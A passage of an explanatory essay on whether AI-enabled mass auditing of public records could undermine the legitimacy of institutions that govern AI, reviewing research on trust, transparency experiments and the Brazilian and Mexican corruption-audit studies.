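# Could AI-driven exposure of institutional failures erode the legitimacy needed to govern AI?

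## What legitimacy is, and how exposure could weaken AI oversight

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) largely through ordinary public institutions. Legislatures write the rules, regulators apply them to the companies that build AI systems, and courts settle disputes. These institutions cannot watch everything a company does. They rely on people accepting decisions they dislike, and on lawmakers continuing to fund the work. Political scientists use the term "legitimacy" for the belief that leads people to accept these decisions.

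AI also makes it easier to check institutions' work. Courts, ministries and agencies publish more rulings, accounts and official statements than anyone has time to read, so auditors and journalists have had to rely on samples and tips. Mass AI auditing is the use of AI to check all or most of an institution's records for errors or misconduct. It could reveal many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, including failures in the institutions responsible for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Publishing these failures might help those institutions do their job better, but it might also weaken their authority to do it.

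### Trust, legitimacy and two kinds of support

Trust is the expectation that an institution will act competently, honestly and in the public's interest. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, points out that people need trust only where they lack proof or complete guarantees. Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide, which leads people to accept even decisions they dislike. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes it as the belief that an authority is "appropriate, proper, and just". Whether a court actually deserves obedience is a separate, normative question. The political scientist James Gibson, who has surveyed Americans about their Supreme Court for decades, sets that question aside in an interview for the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law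 Co-Counsel Season 5, Ep. 5*.

A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. Someone may think the tax office is slow and careless but still pay the bill because parliament gave that office the job, or may admire a foreign regulator but see no reason to obey it. Researchers do not all make this distinction in the same way. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, count trust and confidence as one part of legitimacy, alongside a felt obligation to obey. The distinction is still useful here because a published failure is direct evidence about an institution's competence or honesty, but only indirect evidence about its right to decide.

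In the 1960s the political scientist David Easton drew a related distinction between specific support, which is approval of an institution's current decisions, performance or members, and diffuse support, which is commitment to the institution itself. Diffuse support can outlast disapproval of what the institution does, and surveys usually use it to measure legitimacy. Easton pictured it as a reservoir of goodwill that people draw on in bad years. Gibson compares it to a friendship, which one transgression rarely ends but five in a row might. Pippa Norris later proposed a continuum instead of Easton's two categories. *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) describes it as running from approval of particular officeholders, through trust in institutions, to national identity.

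Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, draws on earlier work with Gregory Caldeira to argue that people learn allegiance to courts early in life, that judicial symbols such as robes reinforce it, and that commitment to democratic values sustains it. If so, news about particular cases should not easily shift this goodwill.

Tyler argues that people judge an authority mainly by the fairness of its procedures: whether they had a say, whether it decided neutrally, whether it treated them with respect and whether they trust its motives. An authority that does well on these can deliver bad news and keep its standing. In another interview, on the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 4*, Tyler separates compliance from acceptance. Drivers comply while a police officer is watching, but acceptance keeps them following the rules after the officer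 has gone. Acceptance also costs less because nobody has to pay for constant surveillance. On Tyler's account, an audit that reveals honest mistakes should damage legitimacy less than one that reveals favouritism, even if there are far more mistakes.

### How surveys measure them

Trust is the easiest to ask about. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveys people on how far they trust institutions such as their national government, courts and police. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents in the latest round had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% had little or none. Courts, police and the civil service tended to score well above national government, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), so a single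 figure for "trust in government" hides large differences between institutions.

O'Neill has another reason to distrust such polls. A patient may trust a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack, and the pollster's question doesn't distinguish between the two. People also tell pollsters they distrust institutions they still use every day, though they could avoid them.

Gibson measures diffuse support by asking Americans whether they agree with three statements: that it might be better to do away with the Supreme Court if it started making many decisions that most people disagree with; that justices who consistently make unpopular decisions should be removed; and that the Court should be less independent and listen more to what people want. Disagreement counts as support, and the average answer gives a score from 0 to 1. To measure specific support, researchers ask whether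 people approve of a judge or a ruling, or whether they find the Court too liberal, too conservative or about right. Many older studies used a question about confidence in the Court's leaders, but Gibson, Caldeira and Kenyatta Spence concluded in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* (2003) that the answers mix short-term and long-term judgements.

All three of Gibson's statements are about unpopular decisions or independence, not dishonesty or error. A respondent could reject every one of them and still want a corrupt judge removed, so a steady score does not prove that exposure did not change attitudes to the Court. The two kinds of support are also hard to separate in practice. In German survey data, Menzner and Schweizer found that answers to the usual questions varied along a single dimension.

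Surveys need separate questions to measure fairness and obedience. Tyler's Chicago survey asked people whom the police had stopped to rate the procedures on a four-point scale from very fair to very unfair. Tyler and Mentovich recount that obedience was harder to measure because all 1,575 respondents said they had never shoplifted. For the next wave, the researchers added finer options near the "never" end of the scale, such as "almost never".

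### Transparency and exposure

Transparency means that people can find out how an institution works and what it decides. Exposure is the publication of a specific failure or piece of misconduct, whether or not the institution agreed to it. A court is transparent if it puts all its rulings online. It is exposure when a newspaper uses those rulings to show that a judge heard cases involving a company in which the judge held shares.

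People often argue about the two as if they were the same. Gibson thinks transparency is good for courts and would put cameras all over the Supreme Court building, because viewers would see the robes and the ceremony. O'Neill observes that trust seems to have fallen as transparency increased. This is weak evidence that transparency reduces trust, since she argues in the same lectures that the evidence for a real fall in trust is poor. More usefully, she explains that openness can produce a flood of information that helps nobody unless someone sorts and assesses it, and the public has to trust whoever does the sorting.

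AI can do that sorting, so exposure could rise steeply without any increase in transparency, because the records are already public and there were just too few people to read them. People would still have to trust whoever does the sorting, which now means whoever runs the AI system.

### The worry in six steps

The argument that exposure could weaken AI oversight needs all of the following to happen.

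1. AI finds more failures. The auditors need access to the records, and the failures have to be real. An auditing system produces flags, which are records it marks as suspect before anyone has confirmed them, and some flags are false positives, where the record turns out to be sound.
2. The public hears of them. Most audit reports have few readers. On the other hand, as O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, remarks, commentators seize on untrustworthy conduct and seldom report the trustworthy kind, which they take to be normal.
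3. Trust in the exposed body falls. It may not, if people expected worse or if they give the body credit for owning up.
4. The fall spreads to other institutions and lasts. People may blame one judge and think no less of the courts, or they may have forgotten the matter a year later. Writing after Watergate, Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, worried about the opposite case, in which distrust of one president becomes distrust of all presidents.
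5. Regulators and courts lose compliance, funding or authority over AI. A company may go on obeying a regulator that the public distrusts, simply because it fears the fine.
6. The loss exceeds the gain from correcting the failures. Officials who expect someone to check every file may make fewer mistakes, and people whom an agency wronged may get redress.

If each step had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 12% chance of holding. The 70% is only an illustration, and the calculation slightly understates the risk, because most of these steps are matters of degree and some harm could occur without the public's involvement. For example, a company's lawyers could use an audit that no newspaper covered to contest a regulator's order.

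Much depends on whether a fall in trust spreads and lasts, and Gibson offers a mechanism for how it could. People hear of an event, assess it, and add that assessment to a running tally of how well the institution performs, which is specific support. The assessment may still count in the tally after they forget the event. If the tally stays low for long enough, it can reduce diffuse support, though democratic values may then rebuild it. On this account, the effect of one scandal should usually fade. A steady stream of small findings, which mass AI auditing would supply, might do more damage than any single finding because the tally would have no time to recover.

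*Your Honor's Misdeeds* (Boston, Kassow and colleagues, 2023) also argues that when misconduct is rare, the public should blame the judge rather than the judiciary, but that if misconduct became pervasive, the public should hold the institution to account. Courts have particular reason to care whether the public thinks misconduct is rare or pervasive, because federal judges in the United States are not elected and depend on others to carry out their rulings.

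### Why the same audit can raise one person's trust and lower another's

Suppose auditors check 1,000 of an agency's decisions and find 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. Whether that is good news depends on what a person expected. A standard statistical model treats a belief as though it were a batch of cases that the person had already seen. If the belief is worth *e* errors in *n* cases, and the auditors find *x* errors in *N* cases, the new estimate of the error rate is:

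(*e* + *x*) / (*n* + *N*)

Suppose an audit finds 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Citizen A expected 10% of decisions to be wrong, and holds that belief as firmly as if A had already seen 10 errors in 100 cases. Adding the audit's cases moves A's estimate to 30/1,100, or 2.7%. Citizen B expected 0.5%, as if B had seen 1 error in 200 cases, and moves to 21/1,200, or 1.75%. The same audit should raise A's trust and lower B's. B's reaction is a disappointment effect, a fall in trust that occurs because the disclosed information is worse than people expected. A still thinks slightly worse of the agency than B does, but the gap between their estimates has shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to about one.

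The direction of the change depends only on whether the audited rate is above or below the expected one, and its size depends on how firmly the person held the belief. If B had held the 0.5% estimate as firmly as if it came from seeing 50 errors in 10,000 cases, the audit would have raised it only to 0.64%. This is roughly how a deep reservoir of goodwill would look in this model.

If AI instead checks 100,000 decisions and finds 2,000 wrong, the rate is still 2%, and both citizens' estimates end up very close to it. But these estimates depend on people hearing the total number of decisions as well as the number of errors. There are now 2,000 failures to write about instead of 20, and news stories often leave the total out. If A hears of 20 errors and pictures them as 20 in 100, A's new estimate is 30/200, or 15%, so an audit that should have reassured A raises A's estimate instead.

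The arithmetic also treats all errors as equal, though people judge some more harshly than others. O'Neill calls deception the real enemy of trust and considers an honest mistake much less serious. A single forged record could reasonably reduce trust in an agency more than 20 miscalculations would.

### Warranted and mistaken distrust

A fall in trust is not always harmful. Citizen B began with too favorable a view of the agency and ended with a more accurate one. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and not trusting the untrustworthy. O'Neill's example of misplaced trust is the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The example of misplaced mistrust is the parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella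 vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease. Surveys of trust use a single scale, so they don't distinguish a fall in misplaced trust from a fall in well-placed trust.

Distrust is warranted when it matches the institution's record, and mistaken when it rests on false positives or when people generalize a finding about one institution to others. O'Neill argues that two notorious cases cannot show that a whole profession is untrustworthy, let alone that it is getting worse.

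Mass AI auditing makes it especially tempting to mistake a rise in published errors for a decline in performance. Suppose an agency makes 100 serious errors in a year and outsiders catch 5 of them. The next year it makes 80, and outsiders with AI catch 40. The agency has made a fifth fewer errors, but anyone who judges by the headlines will see eight times as many and conclude that it is getting much worse.

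The remedy for warranted distrust is to repair the institution, while the remedy for mistaken distrust is better evidence: confirmed findings, published with the total number of cases checked, in a form that outsiders can verify. Audit has two purposes, to make institutions behave better and to help outsiders judge them. O'Neill rejects giving audit results privately to the institution and only PR to the public, even though this might seem safer.

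Even so, accurate beliefs do not guarantee effective oversight. People who learned that a court was corrupt would be right to distrust it, but it might be the only body able to enforce an order against an AI company. The order could then go unenforced until somebody reformed the court.

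## Experiments that show citizens open government data and documents

Researchers can test directly whether learning more about an institution makes people trust it less. They randomly assign participants to see either information about the institution or, in a control group, nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. Because only chance decides who sees the information, a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from it. Participants usually rate the institution from 1 to 5 on competence, honesty and benevolence (acting in citizens' interest).

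Most of these experiments test transparency rather than the exposure of failures. Participants typically read about air quality or how a council reached a decision, with no wrongdoing involved. A few experiments use bad news, including a real mistake by a financial regulator, which is closer to what mass AI auditing would publish.

### Dutch and Korean students

Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, ran three parallel experiments with students in the Netherlands and South Korea. The Dutch students read web pages about a municipality's policy on air pollution. The Korean students read about their central government's policy against identity theft. One experiment gave them a complete account of how officials had made their decisions, another gave a balanced description of the policy with its weaknesses,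 and the last showed either good or bad results. The control groups went straight to the questionnaire. These are the average ratings of the government's competence:

| What the students read | Dutch control group | Dutch readers | Korean control group | Korean readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account of decision-making | 3.38 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 1.73 |
| Balanced account of the policy | 3.22 | 3.02 | 2.37 | 1.97 |
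| Good results | 3.15 | 3.23 | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Bad results | 3.15 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 1.87 |

Three of the Korean groups gave significantly lower ratings than their control groups, by 0.93, 0.40 and 1.06 points. Good results did not raise ratings significantly. No Dutch group differed significantly from its control group, although students who read about bad results gave lower ratings than those who read about good ones. Ratings of honesty and benevolence did not change significantly in either country.

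The researchers suggest that culture explains the gap: Koreans accept larger differences in power between state and citizen and depend more on the state, so they react more strongly to evidence that it is not all-knowing. But the control groups already rated the Korean government's competence below the midpoint of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The two countries' students also read about different problems and different levels of government, so the design cannot separate the effect of culture from that of subject. Korea had recorded more than a million identity thefts in a decade, and that might make people of any culture impatient with an official account of how carefully the government had deliberated. The researchers also suggest that the Dutch may simply be more used to open government and a critical press.

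The Korean experiment on results was also small, with 14 to 19 students in each arm, all from top universities. A fall of a full point on a five-point scale after seeing a few web pages is a very large effect to establish with so few people, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

### Transparency as a "hygiene factor"

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a public administration researcher at Utrecht University, concluded more broadly in the doctoral thesis *Transparency and trust* (2012) that transparency is merely a "hygiene factor". The term comes from research on job satisfaction and refers to things like a clean office, which people resent lacking but hardly notice having. In the thesis's three experiments, openness did not raise trust, and it could lower trust if people were disappointed with how open the government was.

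In this case the openness itself disappointed people, whereas the disappointment effect comes from what the information reveals. An agency that fought to keep its records closed could suffer from both if the records then revealed something bad.

Calling transparency "merely a hygiene factor" is probably too strong as a general rule. A review of 46 studies in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government* (Ripamonti, 2024) describes American research in which Social Security, the public pension system, mailed statements to people. The statements improved their knowledge of the system and made them more confident that it would pay their pensions. In another study, people trusted a police department more after they saw good figures about its work. People may trust government more when the information it releases is useful to them or contains good news, even if openness itself does not raise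 their trust.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *Transparency and Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016) summarize an online experiment they published in 2014, with 570 members of a Dutch city's opinion panel. Participants saw either no pollution figures or one of two versions of a municipal website about air pollution, both showing clean air. The poor version gave a four-year-old figure without explanation, while the good version gave figures no more than an hour old and explained them.

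People who said they already knew a lot about the subject, about 37% of the sample, did not change their view of the city whichever version they saw. Among those who knew little, the effect depended on whether they generally trusted government:

- Trusting people rated the city's competence at 3.18 after the poor website, against 3.41 in the control group. The good website made no significant difference to them.
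- Distrustful people rated its benevolence at 3.44 after the good website, against 2.91 in the control group.

The researchers had expected trust to rise most among people who were already trusting, because people tend to accept information that fits what they believe. Instead, it rose among people who had expected little and were pleasantly surprised, like Citizen A in the belief-updating example. The people who lost trust had expected a competent website and didn't get one. Nobody saw data showing polluted air, so the experiment doesn't show how either group would have reacted to bad news. The effects also appeared only in subgroups, which makes them more likely to be flukes than effects in a whole sample.

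An Irish experiment on the government's handling of the Covid-19 pandemic found the reverse pattern. According to Ripamonti, detailed information raised trust among people who already trusted the government and lowered it among people who did not. Perhaps this is because a pandemic record contains evidence for both favourable and unfavourable views of the government, whereas a reading of clean air is harder to dispute. The belief-updating model assumes that everybody accepts the figures and agrees on what counts as an error. If they don't, the same audit could polarize them further.

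### Reminding people of their right to look

People might value the right to inspect government records even if they dislike what the records contain. If this effect, called *latent transparency*, exists, a government could earn trust by being open even if no one read its records. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) reports two survey experiments that tested the idea on American adults. Participants read general information about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, or the existence of open government data.

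Contrary to the researchers' expectations, awareness of these rights either slightly reduced trust in government agencies or made no difference to it. Ripamonti describes the two experiments. In one, people who read about the Act trusted agencies a little less than both a control group and a placebo group. In the other, two groups read differently worded descriptions of the Act and a third read about data.gov, the federal open data website. None of these three groups differed significantly from the control group in trust.

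One possible explanation is that a law forcing officials to hand over documents reminds people that officials might prefer to withhold them. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that an agency cannot earn goodwill in advance by publishing its records. When a mass AI audit later finds errors in them, people may have little sympathy for the agency for having made the search possible.

### Watching officials decide

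Showing citizens how officials reach decisions can fail to raise trust, or even lower it. In an experiment by the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht, participants who read about how decision-makers set priorities in public health care came to trust health care less. In two later experiments, on culture and leisure and on traffic safety, similar information made no significant difference. Setting priorities in health care, unlike making decisions about a leisure center, means that some patients wait or go without treatment. A full account may therefore force readers to face a choice they would rather not think about.

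In a Dutch experiment, giving people the literal transcripts of a local council's deliberations lowered their trust in the council. Ripamonti also describes two Dutch experiments with more encouraging results for courts and regulators, on which AI oversight depends. In one, learning how the judiciary works appeared to strengthen trust in judges. In the other, openness about a regulator's enforcement decisions raised trust in the regulator. People may trust a court or regulator more when they see it following rules, whereas a council that bargains in public can look petty even when it does its job properly.

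That fits Tyler's view of fair procedure. But the participants saw judges and regulators doing ordinary work. An auditing system would pick out cases where they failed to do that work, so the goodwill created by describing normal procedure might not carry over.

### What an average of 0.13 means

The most optimistic summary of this research is *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), a meta-analysis that pools 436 estimates from 49 studies. It finds that transparency raises trust by an average of 0.13, a statistically significant effect.

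Studies measure trust on different scales, so a meta-analysis first converts their results to a common unit. The 0.13 is therefore not a 13% rise in trust or a change of 0.13 on a five-point questionnaire. The abstract gives the result only as "0.13 points", but the effect is small under either of the two usual units. If 0.13 is a correlation, differences in transparency would account for 0.13², or 1.7%, of the variation in people's trust. If it is a difference in standard deviations, the median person in a group that received information would score higher than about 55% of the group that received none, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

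Transparency did less for trust when people encountered it through a computer, and less when it concerned decision-making, which agrees with the Swedish health-care experiment and the council transcripts. The effect also varied unevenly with the amount of information and how favorable it was (its "color"), so more openness did not steadily produce more trust. The computer result is a little discouraging for mass AI auditing, since almost everything an auditing system reads and publishes will be online.

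Even the small positive average may be too high, because many of the surveys in this field have common-source bias. Respondents typically rate both how transparent the government is and how much they trust it. Cheerful people may give higher ratings on both questions than gloomy people do, so the answers can correlate even if openness has no effect on trust.

A simple model shows how much damage it can do. Suppose each answer is the sum of a person's actual view and that person's general outlook:

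transparency answer = *t* + *m*

trust answer = *r* + *m*

Here *t* is a person's real view of the government's openness, *r* is their real view of its trustworthiness, and *m* is their outlook. If the three are unrelated and outlook accounts for a share *s* of the variation in each answer, the correlation between the two answers is exactly *s*. An outlook that accounted for only 13% of the variation in each answer would therefore produce a correlation of 0.13 by itself. The same correlation could also arise if people who trust the government assume that it must be open.

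Experiments avoid both problems because the researcher, not the participant, decides who gets the information. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2017) reviewed 187 studies and found that surveys tended to link transparency with more trust, while experiments and case studies tended to find mixed or negative effects. The few studies of legitimacy showed the same split.

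Ripamonti shows that common-source bias can explain most of this gap. Of the 46 studies, 20 took both measurements from the same people, and only one of those 20 used a recognized method to limit the bias. About 90% of the other 19 found that transparency raised trust, and none found that it lowered trust. The remaining 27 studies, including the one that limited the bias, had more mixed results: 10 found a positive effect, 8 a mixed one, 6 a negative one and 3 none. Among these 27, the experiments barely differed from the other studies, with transparency raising trust in 5 of the 14 experiments and 5 of the 13 others.

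If the 49 studies in the meta-analysis resemble Ripamonti's 46, its average includes a good deal of this bias, and the true short-term effect of ordinary transparency is probably close to zero. A long-term effect could still exist, because an experiment captures only a few minutes of reading, and people who live under an open government for decades might come to trust it more. Cross-country comparisons are the obvious place to look for such an effect, but their results conflict, and public distrust may itself lead a government to release more information.

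Much of the experimental evidence also comes from one researcher and a few collaborators. Grimmelikhuijsen helped run the Dutch and Korean experiments, the website experiment and the American experiments on latent transparency, and several of these concern local air pollution. The results are therefore less independent than the number of studies suggests, though this is no reason to doubt the individual results.

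### When the news is bad

The closest thing to a test of exposure took place in 2016, when the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), an independent regulator, was about to admit errors in its supervision. Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra knew the date in advance, and for *Breaking bad news without breaking trust* (2018) they surveyed members of the AFM's consumer panel five days before the announcement and again two days after. For the second survey, they divided the 564 people who answered both times into five groups. One read nothing, one read the AFM's press release, and the other three each read a real news article from a different outlet.

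Ratings of the AFM's competence fell in every group:

| What the participants read | Change in competence rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.22 |
| The AFM's press release | −0.26 |
| *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a financial newspaper | −0.52 |
| *De Telegraaf*, the largest national newspaper | −0.48 |
| Nu.nl, a news website | −0.50 |

The control group's rating fell partly because many of its members had already seen the news. People who read an article lowered their rating by 0.25 to 0.30 points more than the control group did, while the press release had no significant effect. Neither the articles nor the press release significantly changed ratings of the AFM's integrity or benevolence compared with the control group. Readers of the articles seem to have concluded that the regulator was less capable than they had thought, but not that it was dishonest or didn't care.

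The researchers offer two reasons why the press release did so little harm. It apologized and explained what the AFM would do better, and it "stole thunder", a term in crisis communication for announcing bad news about yourself before someone else does. The study did not test the second explanation, because all three articles appeared after the AFM had confessed, and no group read about an error that journalists had uncovered on their own. Most people would also learn of the confession from the news, where it did do some damage.

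The participants were an unusual group. Four-fifths were men, their average age was 61, about half invested in the stock market, and all had agreed to answer the regulator's surveys. One of the three researchers worked for the AFM. Still, the regulator and its failure were real, and its critics' articles lowered its score by roughly a quarter of a point.

With mass AI auditing, institutions would often not be the first to disclose their own failures. *The Damaging Effect of Leaks* (2026), a preprint, reports a Swiss experiment that separates the effect of the news from the effect of how it comes out. Researchers showed 2,208 people a fictional news item about a minister whose officials had drafted an air pollution bill with scientists, environmental groups or industry associations. In one version, the minister disclosed this at a press conference. In another, a newspaper obtained the documents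 through a freedom-of-information request, and in a third it got them from a data leak.

Compared with the press conference, the leak reduced trust in the minister by 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and trust in the process behind the bill by 0.76 points. The freedom-of-information request made no measurable difference to either, according to the *Online Appendix for The Damaging Effect of Leaks*. The leak's effect was about 7% of the scale, roughly the same as that of the critical articles about the AFM.

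This is fairly reassuring for AI audits. An audit of published rulings or accounts is much more like the lawful request than the leak, because nobody has to break a rule to get the documents. On average, people did not punish the minister merely because a newspaper had told the story first. The exception was supporters of the minister's party, whose trust was about 0.6 points lower after a freedom-of-information request than after a press conference, perhaps because they had expected their own side to be candid.

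The leak damaged trust in the process at least as much as trust in the minister. This is a small sign that blame can spread from a person to a procedure, though the question concerned one bill, not the whole government. According to the preprint's abstract, leaks do more harm when the information is controversial, but one test in the *Online Appendix* supports this only weakly. When the outsiders were industry associations instead of scientists, the leak lowered trust in the process by a further 0.34 points, but the margin of error included zero. Every group learned of the collaboration, so the experiment can compare the ways it was revealed but cannot show how trust would have differed if it had stayed secret.

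Willingly disclosing awkward facts can even increase trust. *Additional income* (University of Basel, 2025) describes a study in which the university and its partners asked about 14,100 people in seven European countries to rate Twitter posts by invented politicians. Members of parliament gained trust when they revealed their earnings from outside interests, even when the sums were very large. Openness looked good partly because the alternative was a politician who was visibly keeping quiet. An agency that has never faced the question has no silent counterpart to be compared with.

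In other experiments, people reacted to the content of bad news much as one would expect. Ripamonti cites an Argentine study in which participants trusted their local government less after reading that it had missed its targets than after reading that it had met them. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much the bad news lowered trust and how much the good news raised it. Sparks and Hutchens found in *Leaking Trust* that the effect of coverage of a US Supreme Court leak depended mainly on political ideology.

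The AFM had made errors and the Swiss minister had consulted outsiders, but none of these experiments revealed a bribe, a forged record or a judge who favored a friend. If Tyler and O'Neill are right about unfairness and deception, these experiments understate the effect of exposing misconduct. They also deliver a single piece of news and measure the reaction within minutes or days. Nobody has run such an experiment with a stream of confirmed errors over several years.

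### Less corruption, but not more trust

Reducing corruption and improving financial management may be better reasons to open records than building trust. In the review by Cucciniello and colleagues, all seven empirical studies of corruption found that transparency reduced it, and all four studies of financial management found an improvement. Of the 15 empirical studies of trust, seven found a positive effect, three found a negative effect, four found mixed effects and one found no effect. The evidence on accountability was also mixed. According to the review, researchers generally attribute this to a lack of forums where citizens can act on what they learn.

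Counting studies this way ignores the size of the effects, and seven is a small number. *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018), a paper for the Open Government Partnership, an international initiative, pooled 56 studies and found that transparency has a small but statistically significant effect in reducing government corruption. The effect was substantially larger for open budgets and for information published online than for freedom-of-information laws. Field evidence from audits in Brazil and elsewhere can test this better than most of these studies, because it shows what officials did after the findings were published.

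Transparency could reduce corruption without raising trust to the same degree. Officials may change their behavior because they expect somebody to look, even if few citizens ever read the records, while trust can rise only among people who hear about the improvement and believe it. Online publication appears to reduce corruption more than freedom-of-information laws do, but *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* found that computer-mediated transparency did less for trust than other kinds. These findings come from two meta-analyses of different studies, so the contrast is only suggestive.

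## Published corruption findings in Brazil, Mexico and Spain

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money and publishing the results. Journalists and auditors usually look where they already suspect wrongdoing, so places with exposed scandals differ from others to begin with. Choosing municipalities at random keeps suspicion from determining which ones are audited.

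### Brazil's audit lottery

The federal comptroller's office, the Controladoria Geral da União (CGU), held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited journalists and political parties to watch. It then sent 10 to 15 auditors to each chosen municipality for a week or two to check accounts, inspect building work and hear residents' complaints. The CGU sent the full report to prosecutors, the federal court of accounts and the local council, and released a summary online and to the press. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

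Some findings were flagrant. In São Francisco do Conde, in Bahia state, the municipality had hired, without asking for other bids, a firm with no construction experience to build nine kilometres of road. Similar roads cost about R$1 million. The firm collected R$5 million, paid a subcontractor R$1.8 million to do the work, and gave the mayor's family an apartment worth R$600,000.

### What voters did with the findings

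*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 audited municipalities whose mayors could stand again in the local elections of October 2004. The CGU published its findings on 205 of them before the vote and on the other 168 afterwards. Ferraz and Finan counted the corrupt violations in every report, meaning rigged procurement, diverted money and inflated bills. They could then compare mayors who were equally corrupt but differed in whether voters knew about it before the election.

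Publication before the election lowered the re-election rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. That average combines gains for mayors with clean audits and losses for mayors with several violations. When voters learned that auditors had found no violations, about 53% of mayors won re-election, and when they learned of three, about 20% did. Where the findings came out after the election, the rate stayed near 40% almost regardless of what the auditors found. Publication began to hurt mayors at about one violation, so voters seem to have expected roughly that much corruption.

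The size of the punishment is less certain. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, each additional violation cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, but this is significant only at the 10% level and excludes 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them reduces the estimate to 3.8 points, which is not significant. A curved relationship fits the full sample better and implies a fall of 17.7 points for a mayor with three violations.

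Local radio appears to have made a large difference. Where a municipality had one AM station, publishing three violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 points where it had none. In places with a station, a clean report raised the chance by 17 points. Opponents also spread the findings. In the small city of Viçosa, a challenger campaigned with pamphlets and a large television screen in the centre of town, and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

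A voter who replaces a corrupt mayor withdraws specific support from one officeholder but still relies on elections to fix the problem. The voters Ferraz and Finan studied could tell bad mayors from good ones, but Ferraz and Finan did not ask anyone about trust, so their results cannot show whether confidence in local government rose or fell.

### Why corruption fell after an audit

Because the lottery chose some municipalities more than once, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) could also test whether an audit changed officials' later behaviour. It compared municipalities undergoing a repeat audit with those undergoing their first. Auditors found 8% fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities audited before. Ordinary mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, did not fall measurably.

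This is a modest improvement, in line with the small average effect in *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?*. It probably understates the programme's effect, because officials also reacted to audits in neighbouring municipalities. Avis and colleagues estimate that each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM station and by 10.4% in those with local television. They found no such effect where there were no local media. They also found no shift towards other kinds of fraud or towards spending that is harder to check, which would have suggested that mayors had learned to hide corruption better.

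Fear of prosecution seems to explain most of the audits' effect on corruption. An audit increased the likelihood of a later police operation or a mayor's conviction by about 20%, and by 35% in municipalities with a judicial district. The effect of an audit did not differ significantly between first-term mayors and second-term mayors, who could not stand again and so had little to fear from voters. Avis and colleagues repeat a blogger's story that the mayor of São Bento left in a small plane after the radio announced the arrest of a neighbouring mayor.

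The researchers fitted a model of how mayors and voters behave to estimate what caused the reduction. In the model, the expected legal costs of corruption account for 72% of it, mayors' fear of losing votes for 28%, and voters removing the more corrupt mayors for less than 1%. These percentages are less exact than they look, because "legal" costs in the model could include damage to a mayor's reputation, and the simpler comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable contribution from voters' choices.

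In a simulation using the model, raising the chance of an audit by 10 percentage points, which roughly doubles it, cut corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. Mass AI auditing could raise the chance much further, but it would be rash to extend these rough figures to universal auditing because they depend on assumptions about how mayors learn. In an Indonesian experiment that Avis and colleagues describe, 24% of the reported spending on village projects was missing, and making an audit certain reduced this by only 8 percentage points.

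The improvement does not always last. In Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. Avis and colleagues found no sign that the improvement faded in Brazil in the years after an audit. Unlike Brazilian mayors, Puerto Rican politicians could predict when auditors would come.

### Flyers in Mexico

Mexican voters' response to similar findings was more worrying. *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015) reports a field experiment run about a week before the 2009 municipal elections, in 12 municipalities where federal auditors had examined a grant for local infrastructure. In 150 randomly chosen voting precincts, households received a flyer with a pie chart showing how much of the grant the mayor had spent corruptly. Households in another 300 precincts received a placebo flyer showing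 either the share of the grant spent so far or the share spent in poor areas. The remaining 1,910 precincts received no flyer.

The table shows how the corruption flyer changed voting compared with the placebo flyers, in percentage points of registered voters:

| Share of the grant spent corruptly | Municipalities | Turnout | Votes for the incumbent party | Votes for challengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
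| All levels | 12 | −1.30 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| Up to 33% | 8 | −1.78 | −0.67 | −1.10 |
| 33% to 66% | 2 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| More than 66% | 2 | −7.12 | −2.65 | −4.47 |

Turnout in the placebo precincts was 52%, so the overall fall was about one voter in 40. The incumbent party and its challengers both lost about 2.5% of their votes, so those who voted did not punish the incumbent party for the corruption. Its share of the votes cast was 33% with or without the news.

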